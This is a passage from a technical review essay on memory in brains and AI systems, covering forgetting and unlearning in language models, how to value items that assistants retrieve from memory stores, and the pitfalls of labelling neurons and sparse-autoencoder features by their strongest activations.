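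The outcome also depends on how thoroughly the drugs block protein production. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) compared anisomycin alone with anisomycin plus cycloheximide. They used light to stimulate the connections from labelled CA1 cells to the amygdala, rather than stimulating the dentate gyrus. This again made amnesic mice freeze if they had received anisomycin alone, but it had no significant effect if they had received both drugs.

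Kim and colleagues suggest that anisomycin alone stops synapses between the labelled cells from growing, while the combination also stops many of them from forming. They did not test this mechanism here, but in the group's earlier work, blocking protein production for six hours prevented both changes and abolished the response to light. It would also be important to check that the cells could still make the light-sensitive protein after both drugs, as Ryan's group did for anisomycin by counting labelled cells.

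If the explanation is right, a moderate block removes access to the memory and a stronger one may remove the memory itself. But this depends on what counts as storage. According to The Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells*, the earlier work's senior author says that the cells store the memory and the state of their connections determines whether an animal can recall it. On this view, the mice failed to recall a memory they still had. If the connections store the memory, as Ryan and colleagues propose, the same mice had lost it or never formed it. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so more stimulation of the same cells won't settle the disagreement.

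Researchers who agree that the memory survives anisomycin disagree about why natural cues fail to retrieve it. The commentary *Rehebbilitating Memory* cites experiments in which a second dose of the drug, shortly before the test, reversed the amnesia. It argues that the mice learned in an unusual internal state and need to be in that state again to remember. The reversal would be hard to explain if recall always required the synaptic changes that the drug had prevented.

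### Measuring what a wrong answer hides

A language model that picks the wrong answer may still assign the right one a fairly high probability, which can't be seen from its accuracy alone. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.001 before the model learns a fact, 0.9 immediately afterwards, and 0.11 after it has learned other facts. If another answer now has a probability of 0.6, the model usually gets the question wrong, as it did at the start. But the right answer is still 110 times as probable as it was before the model learned the fact.

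Log-probability, the logarithm of such a probability, makes changes of this kind easier to compare. If ℓ₀ is the log-probability before learning, ℓ₁ the value just after it, and ℓ₂ the value at the end, the share of the gain that remains is

$$R=\frac{\ell_2-\ell_0}{\ell_1-\ell_0}=\frac{\ln 0.11-\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.9-\ln 0.001}\approx 0.69$$

The right answer here has only about an eighth of its peak probability, even though R is 0.69, because R isn't the fraction of the probability that remains.

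O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied forgetting by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some copies saw each fact as the same sentence in two formats, while others saw 24 varied examples of it. After the twentieth fact, the copies trained on repeated sentences correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about earlier facts, compared with 46 per cent for those trained on varied examples.

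In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact. In these cases, the sentence stating the fact kept a median of 69 per cent of its original gain in log-probability. Of the models' 327 wrong answers to the questions, 225 (68.8 per cent) contained material from a fact they had learned later. This suggests that newer facts displaced older ones in the answers without completely erasing them from the weights.

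Another experiment supports the idea that later training was responsible. The researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. Accuracy on the first fact was 8 to 9 per cent when the later facts came as repeated sentences, and 44 to 48 per cent when they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. However, later training could have this effect either by overwriting the fact or by blocking access to it.

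The log-probabilities don't settle this either, because they cover only one sentence per fact. A model might retain some of the wording without being able to use the fact. Training on invented facts might also make all sentences of this kind more probable, which would look like retention in a comparison with the original model. Measuring similar sentences about facts the model never learned, or false versions of the same sentence, would help rule this out.

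General damage is another possibility. To test for it, the researchers put the forgotten facts back into the prompt, and the models answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly. But these models were trained on varied examples, while the 69 per cent comes from models trained on repeated sentences, whose weights had probably changed more. Even training on varied examples lowered the average score on a set of general tests from 81 to 62 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues accept that their evidence for lost access is indirect and that they have not shown that the forgotten facts can be recovered.

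### Facts that a model cannot recall

Information can also be inaccessible in an intact model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions without that text. Two asked for the fact in the usual direction (where did the band Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

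The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but knew only about two-thirds to three-quarters of them when they had to answer immediately. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact but all four to count as knowing it. If it passed each test independently with a probability of 0.9, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 per cent of the facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent, even with no difference in access. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the definitions probably account for a smaller gap than this.

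Asking the same question in two formats avoids this problem. Most of the models did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. They evidently had some information about the link in both directions, although recognising an answer takes less information than producing it.

Letting the models reason before answering also helped. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but did not know, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. The encoding tests may have missed some of the second group, but a model can also work out or guess an answer from other encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues therefore did not allow reasoning when they tested for encoding. They think reasoning mainly helps models recall these facts, because a single step links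 each question's subject to its answer.

### Recovery without relearning

Recovering an answer is evidence that the information survived, but only if the system couldn't have inferred the answer or relearned it during the test. *How the Brain Retrieves Forgotten Memories* (2004) describes this as a major challenge in animal experiments, because an animal that seems to remember a task may have relearned it. Similarly, if the tester asks the medical assistant whether the practice closes at 1 pm on Wednesdays and it agrees, it may have got the closing time from the question.

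Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that takes this into account. Unlearning methods train a model to stop giving certain information, but the information may remain in the weights. Deeb and Roger consider it removed only if the weights would be no different, apart from chance, had the fact itself been different. For example, someone examining the weights should be unable to tell whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the condition is

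$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the researchers estimated it by applying an unlearning method to a set of facts, retraining the model on four fifths of them, and testing it on the rest. One set was the years of major twentieth-century events. Learning the year of one event shouldn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so if the retrained model can answer questions about the remaining fifth, the unlearning had probably hidden those answers without removing them.

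For facts from the model's original training, the recovered accuracy was at least 88 per cent of the accuracy of a model given the same retraining but no unlearning. This held for all the methods they tested, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged performance on other tasks. The figure includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test where the comparison model scored 80 per cent, correcting for guesses would reduce the 88 per cent to about 83, which doesn't change the conclusion.

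Guessing, inference and relearning can all be included in the same correction. Let r be the share of correct answers after retraining, and b the share from a model that never learned the tested facts but received the same retraining. If the first model answers correctly whenever it has retained a fact, and otherwise does as well as the second, the share of facts it retained is

$$p=\frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

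Suppose the retrained model scores 70 per cent. If the comparison model only guesses among four options, its score b is 0.25 and p is 0.60. If hints in the retraining facts raise b to 0.55, p falls to 0.33.

Invented facts make it easiest to rule out that a model inferred an answer from other knowledge, and Deeb and Roger also used random birthdays for this reason. But a model has to learn invented facts in extra training, and they found that unlearning may look more thorough for these facts than for facts from the original training. Tests on invented facts can therefore overstate how well unlearning works in practice.

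If retraining doesn't bring the answers back, the result is weaker evidence than if it does, because another method might recover them. Similarly, the audit by Raeesi and Roed found almost no parametric leakage, but another method might find some.

More recently, researchers have recovered facts without retraining the model. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ali Holmov and colleagues on models in which ROME or a related method had replaced facts. Masking less than 10 per cent of the edited weights reversed more than 70 per cent of the edits that the researchers had not used to find the mask. The mask can't have supplied the original facts for those edits, so the model must have kept much of the information that the edits seemed to replace.

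## What retrieval records reveal about an item's value

To ablate an item, someone has to change the system and run it again. A system in everyday use also produces evidence without any intervention, because many assistants log what they retrieve. A retrieval record lists the items retrieved in each episode, usually one question or task, and often whether the system succeeded. Here is an invented record from the assistant at the medical practice, which in this example retrieves two notes for every question:

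| Question | Notes retrieved | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Are you open on Wednesday at 3 pm? | Wednesday hours, August absence | Yes |
| How long is a new patient's visit on Wednesday? | Wednesday hours, double appointments | Yes |
| What goes on the invoice for Wednesday's visit? | Wednesday hours, policy number | Yes |
| Which doctors are in on Wednesday 12 August? | Wednesday hours, August absence | No |

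The Wednesday note appears in every row, and three of the four answers were right. But only the first question needed the note, which was retrieved for the others because they contain the word "Wednesday". Behnam (2026) points out in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that some memory systems use retrieval frequency to decide what to keep. Retrieval frequency measures how well an item matches the questions people ask, not how much it improves the answers.

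Research on what can be learned from these records is new. The papers discussed here are all recent preprints, so other researchers have had little time to check their results.

### When a retrieved item does not help

An item about the right subject may still not help. The system may be able to answer correctly without it, the model may not use it, or it may lead the model to a wrong answer.

*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give stored items the right amount of influence over their answers. Each of 1,500 test questions came with several stored statements. Some should have had no influence on the answer, some should have given limited support, and others should have determined a main conclusion. A second language model judged how much influence each statement actually had.

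The best model, GPT-5.6-SOL, treated every statement correctly in 28 per cent of its answers. It gave at least one statement too much influence in 53 per cent and too little in 36 per cent. Eight of the nine models listed gave statements too much influence more often than too little. The researchers had deliberately added irrelevant statements and ran the models without extended reasoning, so errors may be rarer in ordinary use. But the results make it unsafe to assume that a model used an item just because it was in the input.

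A misleading item can begin as a reasonable guess. In *ConMem*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for a restaurant for a colleague who doesn't eat meat. The assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant leaves out every beef dish. A retrieval record would show the item as a close match retrieved at the right moment, even though it misled the assistant.

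### Following 8,000 attempts to fix bugs

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examines what happens to items after retrieval. The researchers gave a coding agent the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from 12 Python projects. They tested three memory systems, one of them in two configurations, and the agent attempted every task four times with each of these four setups. They compared these 8,000 attempts with 2,000 made without memory.

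The systems differ in how items reach the agent. MemGovern lets the agent search a fixed collection of cards about past software repairs. Mem0 extracts notes from earlier tasks and inserts matching ones at the start of a new task. TencentDB Agent Memory also learns from earlier tasks, and adds general working principles and lists of available documents to every model call.

For each delivery, the researchers reconstructed the exact text the agent received and what else it could see at the time. A language model then read the rest of the attempt and judged whether each item was relevant, accurate and new, whether the agent acted on it, and what followed. An action counted as use of an item only if evidence linked the action to something specific in that item. Running the tests after reading "remember to run the tests" would not count, since the agent would probably have run them anyway.

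Memory made almost no difference to how many tasks the agent solved. The four configurations solved 72.7 to 73.4 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent without memory, and the separate runs without memory already ranged from 71.8 to 75.0 per cent. Most items had little chance to help:

- In an average delivery, between 71.5 and 98.6 per cent of the items were irrelevant, depending on the configuration.
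- The agent made no use of 51 to 80 per cent of the relevant items.
- It acted on only 0.4 to 4.1 per cent of the items in an average delivery.

Redundancy only partly explains why relevant items go unused. In MemGovern and Mem0, about half of the relevant but unused items contained information that was new to the agent, and in TencentDB 90 per cent did.

TencentDB shows that how often an item is delivered can be a misleading guide to its value. The agent received at least one relevant item in 99.8 per cent of its attempts, but the relevant items came mostly from the block of general principles. Excluding items that appeared in at least a tenth of the tasks, the figure drops to 14.3 per cent. Full descriptions of procedures, which the agent could open when it needed them, made up 2 per cent of the delivered text but 86 per cent of the items judged beneficial.

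When the agent did act on an item, the item was much more likely to help than to harm. Of 714 such items, the judge classed 421 as beneficial, 16 as harmful and 64 as having no effect, and could not determine the effect of the other 213. An item's accuracy was a poor predictor of its effect. Only 3 of the 16 harmful items contradicted the evidence, while 10 items that contradicted it still helped, for example because testing a wrong suggestion revealed the real cause of a bug.

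The outcome of a task was also a poor guide to an item's value. Among the attempts with a test result, 89 of the 383 with beneficial use failed, and 5 of the 16 with harmful use succeeded. In one of these five, a stored procedure about a different bug sent the agent to the wrong component, but the agent noticed and fixed the right one. In 71 attempts with memory, the agent solved a task it had never solved without memory, but in 64 of these it had not acted on any item. Crediting every retrieved item when a task succeeds would therefore mostly credit items for successes that were due to chance.

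These judgements can't replace an ablation. Xu and colleagues describe them as observations of what happened and don't claim to know what would have happened without the item. About two thirds of the attempts with beneficial use were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four attempts without memory, so the items may have made the work easier without changing the result. The judge was a language model that had seen the correct solution to each task. Some of MemGovern's cards overlapped with discussions of the test problems, which may have made that system look more useful than it would be on new tasks.

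### Items that the system never retrieves

An item that never reaches the model leaves even less evidence. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, divide the effect of keeping an item m in a store into two factors. Let R be the set of items the system retrieves for a question q. Then

$$U(m)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\,P(m\in R\mid q)\times U_R(m\mid q)\,\big]$$

P is the probability of retrieving the item for that question. U_R is the item's effect once retrieved, compared with giving its place to another item. The average covers all the questions the system receives. U_R is multiplied by P because an item can't affect the answer if the system doesn't retrieve it, since the model then reads the same text whether or not the item is in the store.

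Suppose a fifth of the questions to the medical assistant are about Wednesday hours. The assistant retrieves the Wednesday note for half of these, depending on their wording, and the note then raises the chance of a right answer by 0.6. It also retrieves the note for a tenth of the other questions, where it has no effect:

| Question | Share of questions | Chance of retrieval | Effect once retrieved | Product |
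|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday hours | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Anything else | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The note's overall effect is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. We have to multiply before averaging, because multiplying the average chance of retrieval (0.18) by the average effect once retrieved (0.12) would give only 0.02.

If the assistant never retrieved the note, deleting it would have no effect, whatever the note said. That result would be accurate for the current assistant, but it would not show that the note was worthless, because a better search or a differently worded question might make it useful later. Repeating the deletion test would not reveal this, since every run would compare two identical inputs.

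Behnam and Wang measured how common the problem is on two benchmarks that mark which stored items a question requires. LongMemEval tests chat assistants on long histories, with an average of 487 stored items per question. LoCoMo, which Dai and colleagues also used, consists of questions about long conversations. The system had room for six items. It never retrieved 61 of the 113 required items (54 per cent) in the main LongMemEval sample and 67 per cent of the 359 in LoCoMo. Deletion tests would give the unretrieved items an effect of zero, although the benchmarks mark them as necessary.

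Retrieving a few more items would not solve this. In a test of Mem0 with an average of 291 stored items, the system would have had to retrieve 138 to include half of the required items it had missed. On LongMemEval, correctness remained near 0.2 until the system had retrieved everything a question required, and then rose to 0.73. A retrieved item can therefore have almost no effect because another required item is missing, as with the linked notes about Wednesday and the pharmacy.

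### Reserving slots for random items

Behnam and Wang's remedy is to intervene in retrieval instead of in the store. The normal search fills most of the slots in the model's input, and items chosen at random from a pool fill the remaining few. The experimenter can then estimate an item's effect by subtracting the average score without it from the average score with it. Because the choice is random, the difference can't be due to the search selecting the item for certain kinds of questions.

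The researchers also balance the choices so that every item in the pool appears about equally often. Two random slots in each of 90 episodes make 180 places to fill, so each of the 32 items in the pool appears five or six times. If the items were drawn independently each time, about a third of them would appear fewer than five times.

Five or six appearances still give a very imprecise estimate for any one item. If answers are either right or wrong and half are right, the standard error is

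$$0.5\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5.6}+\tfrac{1}{84.4}}\approx 0.22$$

An item that raises the chance of success by 0.2 would often appear to have no effect. The estimates are more useful for comparing groups of items, which is how the researchers evaluated them.

They used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen required item gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen item that is not required, with ties counting as half. Suppose two required items have estimates of 0.3 and 0, and three others have 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which makes six pairs. The first required item is higher in all three of its pairs, while the second is higher in one, tied in one and lower in one, so the AUC is (3 + 1.5) / 6 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

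On LongMemEval, randomly removing items from the store gave an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Using random slots raised the AUC to 0.66 with the same number of test runs. The two methods differed by only 0.003 for items that the system usually retrieved. Almost all of the improvement came from items that the normal search never found. This supports the explanation that the store-based tests failed because they left the model's input unchanged.

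An AUC of 0.66 is still modest, partly because averaging over questions hides effects on only a few of them. On LoCoMo, 77 of 109 required items were relevant to only one question in thirty. An effect of 0.6 on one question averages 0.02 over all thirty. When the researchers estimated effects separately for each question, the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.78. However, no way of combining these estimates predicted an item's contribution to other questions well, with correlations of at most 0.10. An experimenter can therefore learn how an item affects the tested questions without learning whether it is worth keeping.

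Another limitation is that the researchers made sure the pool contained the items relevant to the test questions, though in practice nobody would know which items those are. They also tried three rules that a real system could use to select the pool, and these found almost none of the required items. Random slots can reveal the value of a neglected item once it is in the pool, but finding the right candidates in a large store remains unsolved.

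### Four notes retrieved in pairs

A retrieval record can be uninformative even about items that the system retrieves often. Behnam shows this with a store of four items, in which the system retrieves each possible pair once. The resulting six episodes seem more than enough to estimate four values.

Assume for now that every item makes a fixed contribution to the score. There are then five unknowns, because the system also has a baseline score with nothing retrieved. Call the baseline b and the values of the items v. The expected score for a pair is

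$$\text{score}(i,j)=b+v_i+v_j$$

Now add any number s to each value and subtract 2s from the baseline. Every episode contains two items, so the changes cancel:

$$(b-2s)+(v_i+s)+(v_j+s)=b+v_i+v_j$$

The following invented numbers give three accounts of the same record, with s equal to 0, 0.1 and −0.2:

| | First account | Second account | Third account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
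| Value of A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value of B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Value of C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Value of D | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Predicted score for A and B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Predicted score for C and D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The accounts' predictions also agree for the other four pairs. Item D is useless in the first account, helpful in the second and harmful in the third, and we could not determine which is right from any number of further pairs.

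Standard statistical software would still report a value for each item. When several solutions fit equally well, a common rule is to choose the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. This gives a baseline of 0.25 and values of 0.275, 0.175, 0.075 and, for D, −0.025. A reader might delete D as slightly harmful, although the minus sign comes from the rule and not from the record.

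Theorem 1 in Behnam's paper generalises the example. If every episode retrieves exactly k items, the record determines no item's value, however many episodes it contains. The proof uses the same cancellation, with ks in place of 2s:

1. Add s to the value of every item.
2. Each episode contains k items, so its predicted score rises by ks.
3. Subtract ks from the baseline, and every prediction returns to what it was.
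4. The record therefore fits equally well for every s, but each item's value is different.

An item's value here means its Shapley value, which equals v when contributions are additive. The theorem also holds when items interact, because interactions add unknowns without resolving any of the ambiguity.

Fixed retrieval sizes are very common in research. Behnam checked fourteen benchmarks in 55 configurations and found that none of the resulting records determined the value of any item. Besides using fixed sizes, most of the benchmarks give each question or document its own store. If a question has its own ten paragraphs and the system answers it only once, ten values have to be worked out from one score.

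Items that the system always retrieves together cause a similar problem, even if the number of items retrieved varies. Suppose the notes about Wednesday hours and the August absence appear in exactly the same episodes. Raising the value of one by s and lowering the other by s changes no prediction, so the record can at most determine their sum. A useless note can therefore get credit for the other note's success. Behnam recommends treating such a group as one unit, which loses only the division of credit within the group, and the record could not determine that anyway.

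### Varying how many items the system retrieves

In the four-item example, adding two episodes, one that retrieves a single item and one that retrieves three, determines all the values. If A is retrieved alone, the three accounts predict scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, so the observed score can distinguish among them. Either episode would be enough if scores had no random variation.

In a real system, varying the number of retrieved items is necessary but often not sufficient. Suppose the system retrieves three, five or eight items, always from the top of a fixed ranking for each question. Each question then always retrieves its top three items. If no other question retrieves them, we can raise the value of each question's top three by s/3 and lower the baseline by s without changing any prediction, so the values of these items remain undetermined even though the number retrieved varies.

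Behnam's method, LEDGER, therefore varies both how many items the system retrieves and which ones. It fills about 40 per cent of the slots with the least often retrieved of the twenty items most similar to the question, and the rest with the best matches as usual. Behnam tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after putting all the paragraphs into one shared store. Varying only the number determined the values of 0.1 per cent of the items, whereas LEDGER determined 79.7 per cent.

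The effect on accuracy differed between three sets of questions:

| Questions | Required evidence found by ordinary retrieval | Change in accuracy with LEDGER | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93% | −2.6 points | −4.2 to −0.9 |
| LongMemEval | 46% | +0.8 points | −1.9 to 3.8 |
| LoCoMo | 24% | +2.7 points | 1.0 to 4.4 |

Less familiar items can push useful ones out of the model's input, which matters most when ordinary retrieval works well. LEDGER lost 6.9 points on HotpotQA questions where ordinary retrieval had found all the evidence and gained 0.7 on the rest. When ordinary retrieval misses most of the evidence, as on LoCoMo, trying other items can recover some of it. The gain on LongMemEval could be due to chance.

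These figures don't include the accuracy lost by combining separate stores. On LongMemEval, answering from one large store lowered accuracy by 15.7 points compared with giving each question its own store. A deployed assistant usually has a single store already, so this loss mainly affects benchmarks.

Even when the record determines an item's value, the estimate may still be imprecise. To get the figure of 79.7 per cent, Behnam ran 300 questions 24 times each, and the average item appeared about 13 times. If half of the answers are right, the standard error for an item with 13 appearances is at least 0.14. The record could eventually show a small benefit from such an item, but only after many more episodes.

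### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 still allows items to be compared, though its wording might suggest otherwise. In every column of the table of three accounts, A is worth 0.1 more than B and 0.3 more than D. The record determines these differences because it includes comparisons in which only one item changes, such as A with C against B with C. The differences are enough to rank the four items and decide which to delete first, but not to decide when to stop, because the lowest-ranked item may still be useful.

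The differences may also be enough to predict an ablation effect. If a system always retrieves two items, it will replace a deleted one with the next in its ranking. Deleting A and letting D take its place lowers the score by 0.3 in all three accounts. Behnam and Wang also hold the number of items constant when they define an item's effect once retrieved, so the theorem does not rule out estimating that effect. We still don't know how the system would perform if it retrieved fewer items or none.

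Retrieval records do not always determine the differences between items' values, however. If a system answers a question only once, we can't separate the contributions of the items it retrieved. Interactions between items can also hide differences between their Shapley values. Suppose a store has ten items and the system always retrieves two. If we lower item A's own contribution by s and add a bonus of s whenever A appears with any other item, no prediction changes, because each episode with A contains exactly one other item and the two changes cancel. But A's Shapley value rises by 3.5s (4.5s from the nine bonuses, minus s), while every other item's rises by only 0.5s. A could therefore move up or down the ranking without any change in the record. We could still compare how well the system does with A and with another item, B, alongside the same partners. This comparison is more relevant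 than Shapley values to a system that always retrieves two items.

The theorem also does not apply if the agent chooses when to search, because the number of items retrieved then varies between episodes. But such an agent may search more often when a task is hard, which can make a useful note look worse than a useless one. Suppose one note is retrieved only for hard questions and raises the success rate from 40 to 50 per cent, while another is retrieved only for easy questions and leaves the rate at 90 per cent. Behnam acknowledges that LEDGER's values on real records describe an association between retrieval and success, which need not be causal.

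A few controlled runs can provide information that retrieval records lack. An experimenter can measure the baseline directly by turning retrieval off for some questions. In the four-item example, a baseline of 0.2 would be consistent only with the first account, which would determine all four values. The experimenter can also run the system on the same question with and without one item, which keeps the question's difficulty constant. If the system never retrieves the item, the experimenter has to insert it into the model's input, because deleting it from the store would change nothing.

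Zhang and colleagues use this kind of comparison to decide whether to store an item. Their method generates three requests. The item should help with the first, should make no difference to the second, and might mislead on the third, which could, for example, be about a different person. A language model answers each request with and without the item. One judge compares the quality of the answers without being told which was written with the item, and another checks whether the item caused the difference.

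The decisions matched users' own choices in 75.2 per cent of 1,079 cases, only slightly better than the 72.2 per cent that storing everything would have achieved, because users wanted to keep most of the items. The average of the success rates on items to keep and items to reject showed a larger improvement, at 64.2 per cent compared with 50 per cent for storing everything. However, the requests are invented, so the comparison can miss effects that appear only in real use.

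Retrieval records can narrow down which items to remove in a controlled test. In the coding experiment, for example, two cards accounted for 7 of MemGovern's 10 harmful items, and the judge found harm every time the agent acted on either card. Deleting these two cards and repeating the affected tasks would test the judge's finding without ablating the whole collection.

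## Inferring what an item means from the queries that use it

The queries that retrieve an entry in a learned table are often the first evidence available of what it means. This evidence is incomplete because the entry's key determines which queries retrieve it, while what it contributes to the answer depends on its value.

Suppose a travel agency's assistant retrieves the same note for 100 questions about Paris hotels. Someone who saw only these questions would call it the note about Paris hotels. When a tester deletes it, only four answers change, and all four are about which currencies guests can pay in. The other questions were about matters such as parking and location, which the note doesn't cover. Here is the note with two variants:

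| Key | Value | Questions that retrieve it | Answers that change when it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris hotels | Our partner hotels accept US dollars | 100 about Paris hotels | 4, about currency |
| Paris hotels | Breakfast ends at 10 am | The same 100 | 7, about breakfast |
| Lisbon hotels | Our partner hotels accept US dollars | 60 about Lisbon hotels | 3, about currency |

The first two notes are retrieved for the same questions but have different effects. The first and third help with the same subject, but no question retrieves both. A record of the queries that retrieve an item is therefore direct evidence about its key but only indirect evidence about its value.

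Many assistants compute a note's key from its text, so a tester who rewrites the note to change only its value has to keep the old key, or other questions may retrieve the note. Keys and values are easier to separate in a learned table, because each entry's weight depends only on the query and the keys.

### From the strongest queries to a name

Researchers who want to label part of a neural network usually reason like this:

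1. Run many inputs through the network and keep those that activate the part most strongly.
2. Look for a theme that these inputs share.
3. Name the part after the theme.
4. Conclude that the part's role in the network has to do with this theme.

Examining only the queries that match an entry most strongly discards most of the evidence. Suppose a table entry matches ten queries with a strength of 0.9 and another 10,000 with a strength of 0.05. The strong matches total 9 and the weak ones 500, so 98 per cent of what the entry adds to the network's signals comes from queries outside the top ten. The weak matches may be too faint to change any answer, but we can't tell from the top ten alone.

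The theme in the second step may come from the choice of texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. For a sample of neurons in the final layer, they looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated the neuron most. Neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each of these three collections:

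| Collection | Examples of the strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | Events with an exact date |
| Novels | Someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket |

Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 different themes across the four collections. The researchers also tried random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been chosen at random. Both found a theme in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent for random directions, and 14 per cent for random sentences. A clear theme is thus poor evidence that the network uses a neuron to represent that theme, because an arbitrary direction would probably have one too.

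This happens partly because BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. Similarly, the ten easternmost houses in each of four countries would probably be in one village whose people share a dialect, but the dialect would differ between countries, so "east" would not mean any of them. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One reported 40 themes in 25 sets of sentences, and another reported 23 in 40.

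Some neurons did have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity increased. In any one collection, this was true of 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. It was true in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, still far more than chance would produce across all four. Most of the regularities in one collection therefore did not carry over to the others.

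Using a more varied collection of texts helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token and reports that the texts that most strongly activated these neurons came from at least two different parts of a mixed collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

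### Descriptions that predict too much or too little

A label should predict how a neuron responds to inputs that weren't used to choose the label. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), all from the roughly 1,700 that scored highest in the original evaluation.

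A neuron may fail to respond to a text that fits its description, or respond to one that doesn't, and the study tested for both errors. On average, the neurons responded to 64 per cent of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the texts they responded to fitted the descriptions. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also responded in one about Philadelphia. The descriptions still predicted responses far better than descriptions assigned to neurons at random, which predicted essentially none.

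The original scores missed these errors because they came from only ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random texts mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand does, the probability is

$$1-(1-0.001)^5\approx 0.005$$

A description that is wrong about half of what it covers would therefore get a perfect score more than 99 per cent of the time.

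Huang's group also tested the fourth step, that the model uses the neurons to process the concepts in their descriptions. For example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter then replaces the activity of some neurons with their activity on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

The researchers ran tests of this kind on tasks such as converting units, choosing verb tenses and naming capitals. On most of these, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random, although those with descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words in the test inputs did much better than either. In the first layer, the top fifth of these accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect. Activity measured on the task itself was therefore informative,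 but the written descriptions lacked much of that information.

The test is less informative about any single neuron. Huang and colleagues found no task in which copying the activity of one neuron changed the answer, as we would expect if the information is spread over hundreds of them. Copying activity changes how strongly a neuron responds but not its outgoing weights, so it does not swap the stored value.

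### Features with a different meaning at each end

Many researchers now label features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. This is a second network that rewrites the signals x in one layer as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature's row in the first matrix determines which inputs activate it, much like a key. Its column in the second matrix determines what it adds to the signal, much like a value.

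Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, described both the inputs that activate such features in the language model Gemma 2 and the outputs the features promote. In their example, a feature responds to words about cats but promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Calling it a cat feature would describe only when it is active. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7 per cent had different meanings at the two.

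We should expect some difference, because a language model predicts what comes next, so a feature that responds to "New" might well promote "York". The figure also depends on how strictly one defines sameness of meaning, and on the judgments of language models. When a second model checked whether the output descriptions were good enough, it agreed with the first in 87 per cent of cases. But even if the true figure were much lower, it would be risky to infer what a feature does from the inputs that activate it.

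Their test of the input descriptions includes near misses, which the original scores for the GPT-2 neurons lacked. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not. If A is the share of the first group that activates it and B is the share of the second that doesn't, the score is

$$S=\frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

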